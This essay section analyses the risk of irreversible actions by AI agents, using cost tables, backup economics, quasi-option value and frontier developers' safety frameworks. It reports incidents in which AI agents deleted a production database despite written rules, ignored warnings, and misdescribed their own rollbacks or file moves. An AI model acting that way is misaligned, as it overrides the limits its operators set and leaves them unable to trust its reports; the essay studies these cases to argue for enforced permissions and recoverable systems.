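Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified each call, and about 8,000 (0.8 per cent) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Somebody presumably wanted most of these actions, so the figure measures how often agents could do permanent harm rather than how often they did.

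At 0.8 per cent of tool calls, irreversible actions would occur about once every two sessions, given the average of 59 calls a session in the *SWE-chat* collection. The share may well be lower for coding agents, which make up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and would be far higher for an agent that answers customers' emails. Anthropic warns that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

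Claude judged each call from the text around it and could not see the systems receiving it. Until April 2026, a volume deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, while one deleted through its API was gone immediately. A classifier that did not know this could easily misjudge whether either deletion could be undone. An organisation can find out which of its agents' actions are reversible by listing the actions they can take and trying to undo each one on test data.

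### When one loss ends the company

The refund company's expected gain from its agent is $770,000 every year, but the agent could still put it out of business. Suppose the company pays out all its profits to its owners, and the $3 million loss from a single deletion would close it. At an average of 0.2 deletions a year, its chance of lasting five years is e^(−0.2 × 5), or about 37 per cent. Its chance of lasting ten years is about 14 per cent.

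Of 1,000 such companies, about 632 would close within five years, and the gains of the others would still keep the average positive. But each company gets only its own result, and one that has closed cannot make up its loss in a later good year. The $3 million also leaves out the profits the company would have made if it had stayed open.

Keeping the profits would help, though slowly. The company gains $1.37 million in each year without a deletion, so after three such years it would have about $4.1 million, enough to survive one deletion. It has only a 55 per cent chance of going three years without one. Its owners may prefer to take the profits each year, because they keep what the company has already paid them. If it closes, limited liability usually leaves its suppliers and customers with the unpaid bills.

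Making each deletion survivable is far more practical for the company than making deletions rarer. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years, it would need a rate of about one deletion in 195 years, or 1 in 195 million tasks. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate at the current workload would take nearly 600 years without a deletion.

### The value of waiting to learn

A company may gain by delaying a permanent action even if the expected result of acting now is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about developing wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Leaving the land alone has extra value if people might learn more about what it is worth, because they can still develop it later but cannot restore it after development. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying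 an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete old billing records that cost $50,000 a year to store, and the company is planning two years ahead. There is a 20 per cent chance that the company will need the records for a court case, in which case not having them would cost $400,000. The company will know in a year whether it needs them.

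| Choice | Records not needed (80%) | Records needed (20%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $100,000 gain | $300,000 loss | $20,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $50,000 gain | $0 | $40,000 |
| Keep both years | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as deleting the records now, even though it costs $50,000 in storage, because the company can still delete them later if it turns out not to need them. A company that compared only deleting now with keeping the records would overlook this option and delete them.

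The extra value comes entirely from learning. If the company learned nothing during the year, deleting the records in the second year would save $50,000 against an expected cost of $80,000, so it would keep them and gain nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore the full $40,000. If the company might not get an answer within the year, waiting would still be better as long as the chance of getting one was above one half.

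For agents, the wait can be very short. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A language model's account of its own reasons may be invented, but the lack of a check fits what happened. Reading Railway's documentation or asking Crane would have taken minutes, and the delay would have done almost no harm. A rule that an agent must pause before any irreversible step therefore makes sense, provided that somebody uses the pause to gather information.

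Waiting can also cause permanent losses. A company that delays a working fraud check for a year will not recover the money stolen that year. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours the choice that is easier to reverse later, which is often to wait but sometimes to act.

### Paying to make harm recoverable

Suppose the refund company pays $60,000 a year for a separate backup of its billing database, in an account that the agent cannot reach. It cuts the cost of a deletion from $3 million to $200,000:

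| | Without the backup | With the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of each | $3 million | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| Backup | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $100,000 |

The company saves $500,000 a year on average, though the agent is no more reliable than before. The company can also cover a $200,000 loss from the same year's savings, so a deletion no longer threatens to put it out of business.

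The cheaper backups considered earlier cost $20,000 a year and cut the cost of a deletion to $300,000. Their total cost is only $80,000 a year if the agent never deletes them along with the database, but the copies Crane was relying on were deleted that way. If the chance that one deletion would destroy both is more than about 4 per cent, the separate backup costs less overall.

A backup also has to work when somebody needs it. If one restore in ten failed, the expected loss from deletions would be $96,000 instead of $40,000, and the company's chance of lasting five years would be about 90 per cent. The support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a Railway customer who deleted a database volume by mistake and reattached it before the final deletion date, but still could not read the data. The volume held only development data, so the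 customer found the problem without serious loss. Railway now advises customers to use three kinds of backup for live databases, including a copy that they control entirely and can test cheaply.

How long a supplier keeps backups matters when nobody notices the damage at once. Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent wipes the database, users will complain within minutes. But if it corrupts a few old invoices and staff find out after ten days, every remaining daily copy will contain the errors, and the company will have to go back to a weekly one.

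Delayed deletion works in the same way. The system hides the data at first and removes them only after a set period, which on Railway is now 48 hours for every route. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody notices in time:

rate of permanent deletions = rate of deletions × P(not noticed within the delay)

If an agent's deletions become permanent only after a delay, and staff notice and reverse 99 in 100 unwanted deletions in that time, permanent losses become 100 times rarer. A 48-hour delay hardly helps with tax records that someone opens once a year, because staff are unlikely to notice the deletion in time.

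With versioned data, each change creates a new copy and leaves the old one in place, so staff can return to the version from before the agent's mistake. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends both versioning and *journaling*, in which the system records each operation before carrying it out. Staff can use the journal to find which of the agent's changes to reverse, and keep the correct work it did during the same period.

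A spending cap limits a loss but does not reverse it. If the refund agent normally pays out about $274,000 a day and the company caps it at $300,000, a fault that makes the agent issue extra refunds can add at most about $26,000 to the usual daily total. The cap would not detect refunds that went to the wrong people in normal amounts, and the company would still have to ask for the money back.

None of these tools should rely on the agent to repair its own damage. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as though it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it searched for files that were no longer there, because its repairs started from the same error about what was on the disk. Replit's agent was similarly wrong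 about its own rollback.

If an agent sends a password to an outsider, the company can change the password, but it cannot change a leaked medical history or leaked details of a customer's childhood. As Vanlightly notes, a recipient who has read an email cannot unread it. A threat sent to a customer or a drug dose given to a patient cannot be taken back either. A company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person or another program can stop them, but once a message has gone out, the company can only try to limit the consequences.

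### A budget of zero

For the refund agent, a budget of zero deletions meant that the company would withdraw the agent's database access after the first deletion. That rule is reasonable if the company can recover from one deletion, but it acts too late if a single deletion would force the company to close.

An organisation might set a budget of zero for database deletions. No test can show that an agent meets this standard, because a test without deletions only puts an upper limit on the deletion rate. If the agent can delete the database, the organisation has accepted some chance that it will. The organisation can enforce this budget only by withholding permission to delete the database or, if the job requires that permission, by not deploying the agent.

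Lemkin, Crane and Yue had each forbidden what their agents did, but only through instructions. Yue's agent lost the instruction, Lemkin's Replit agent carried on despite the warnings it was given, and Crane's agent at PocketOS broke written rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems receiving an agent's requests should enforce the limits.

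An operator can give an agent a destructive permission without knowing it. Crane thought that the token his agent found could only add and remove web domains, but it could delete anything in the account, including his database. Crane says that Railway offered no narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says that it did but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. An organisation that wants a budget of zero therefore has to look for every password and token that the agent could find, and test on a copy what each one can do.

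If the company withheld database access from the refund agent, engineers would have to do its 500 operations a year at $200 each, for a total of $100,000. The separate backup and the remaining expected losses cost the same amount. Engineers sometimes delete databases too, so the company would want a backup either way, and with one in place, a strict ban on database access is hard to justify on cost.

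A budget of zero makes more sense for harms that are both permanent and too large for the victim to bear. Many permanent harms are trivial, such as revealing a customer's shoe size, and a company that allowed none of them could not let an agent write to customers. Disclosing the address of someone in hiding meets both conditions, and the company gives up very little by keeping addresses from the agent.

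### What counts as acceptable when the harm is catastrophic

Restoring a backup cannot undo an epidemic or a war, and even a public backstop would only compensate survivors financially. Developers of the most capable models therefore publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and the conditions under which they will withhold a model.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, applying them with a safety margin, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the acceptable level themselves, but must express it in measurable tiers of model capability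 and define those tiers in advance so that they cannot loosen them just before a release. METR (2025) offers an example framework that follows the Code closely, with sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on when a developer's models might reach a higher tier.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets its risk levels by what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create entirely new routes to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and must have safeguards during development for a Critical one.

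Both documents specify what a developer should test, but neither sets a probability of catastrophe above which the developer must stop. HSE does set a limit for major industrial accidents, 1 in 5,000 a year. Without such a limit, two AI developers could each call their risk acceptable when one meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. Outsiders also have little to check a developer's decision against, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

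Putting a number on these risks would let governments add up those that look small one at a time. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the combined chance would be about 1 per cent a year and 18 per cent over 20 years. It would also show when ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is too permissive. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year, or $142 million at the American value of a statistical life, and a developer that earns billions could justify that on expected value alone.

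Nobody can measure such a probability. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and forecasts of much more ordinary model behaviour are often wrong by a factor of ten. The chance also depends on what attackers do and how well governments respond, which the developer does not control. A developer whose estimate came out at 1 in 900 could change an assumption and report 1 in 1,100 to stay under a limit of 1 in 1,000. A capability test is harder to adjust this way because other people can repeat it and see whether the model completes the task.

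Uncertainty about the risk can itself make a model fail a limit, however. Suppose a developer's experts think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 3,600, within a factor of four of the worst estimate. The model would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000, although three of the four estimates meet it. Better evidence could rule out the worst estimate and let the model pass, so a limit would give the developer a reason to look for that evidence. But someone can always suggest an alarmingly high estimate, so the objection about unrealistic worst cases applies here too.

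Numerical limits seem useful for choosing capability tiers, but too easy to manipulate to be the only test for a release. A regulator could set the limit, and developers could explain publicly why a model below a given tier would stay within it. The regulator would then enforce the tier, which it can check, and move it if the explanation proved wrong. Letting developers set the limit has the same weakness as letting the refund company's owners decide how much risk its creditors should bear.

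Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies to how a developer releases a model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can offer it to a small group, watch what happens and switch it off. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot take them back. If both kinds of release look equally safe today, hosting the model is the better choice while people are still learning what it can do, because the developer can still publish the weights later.
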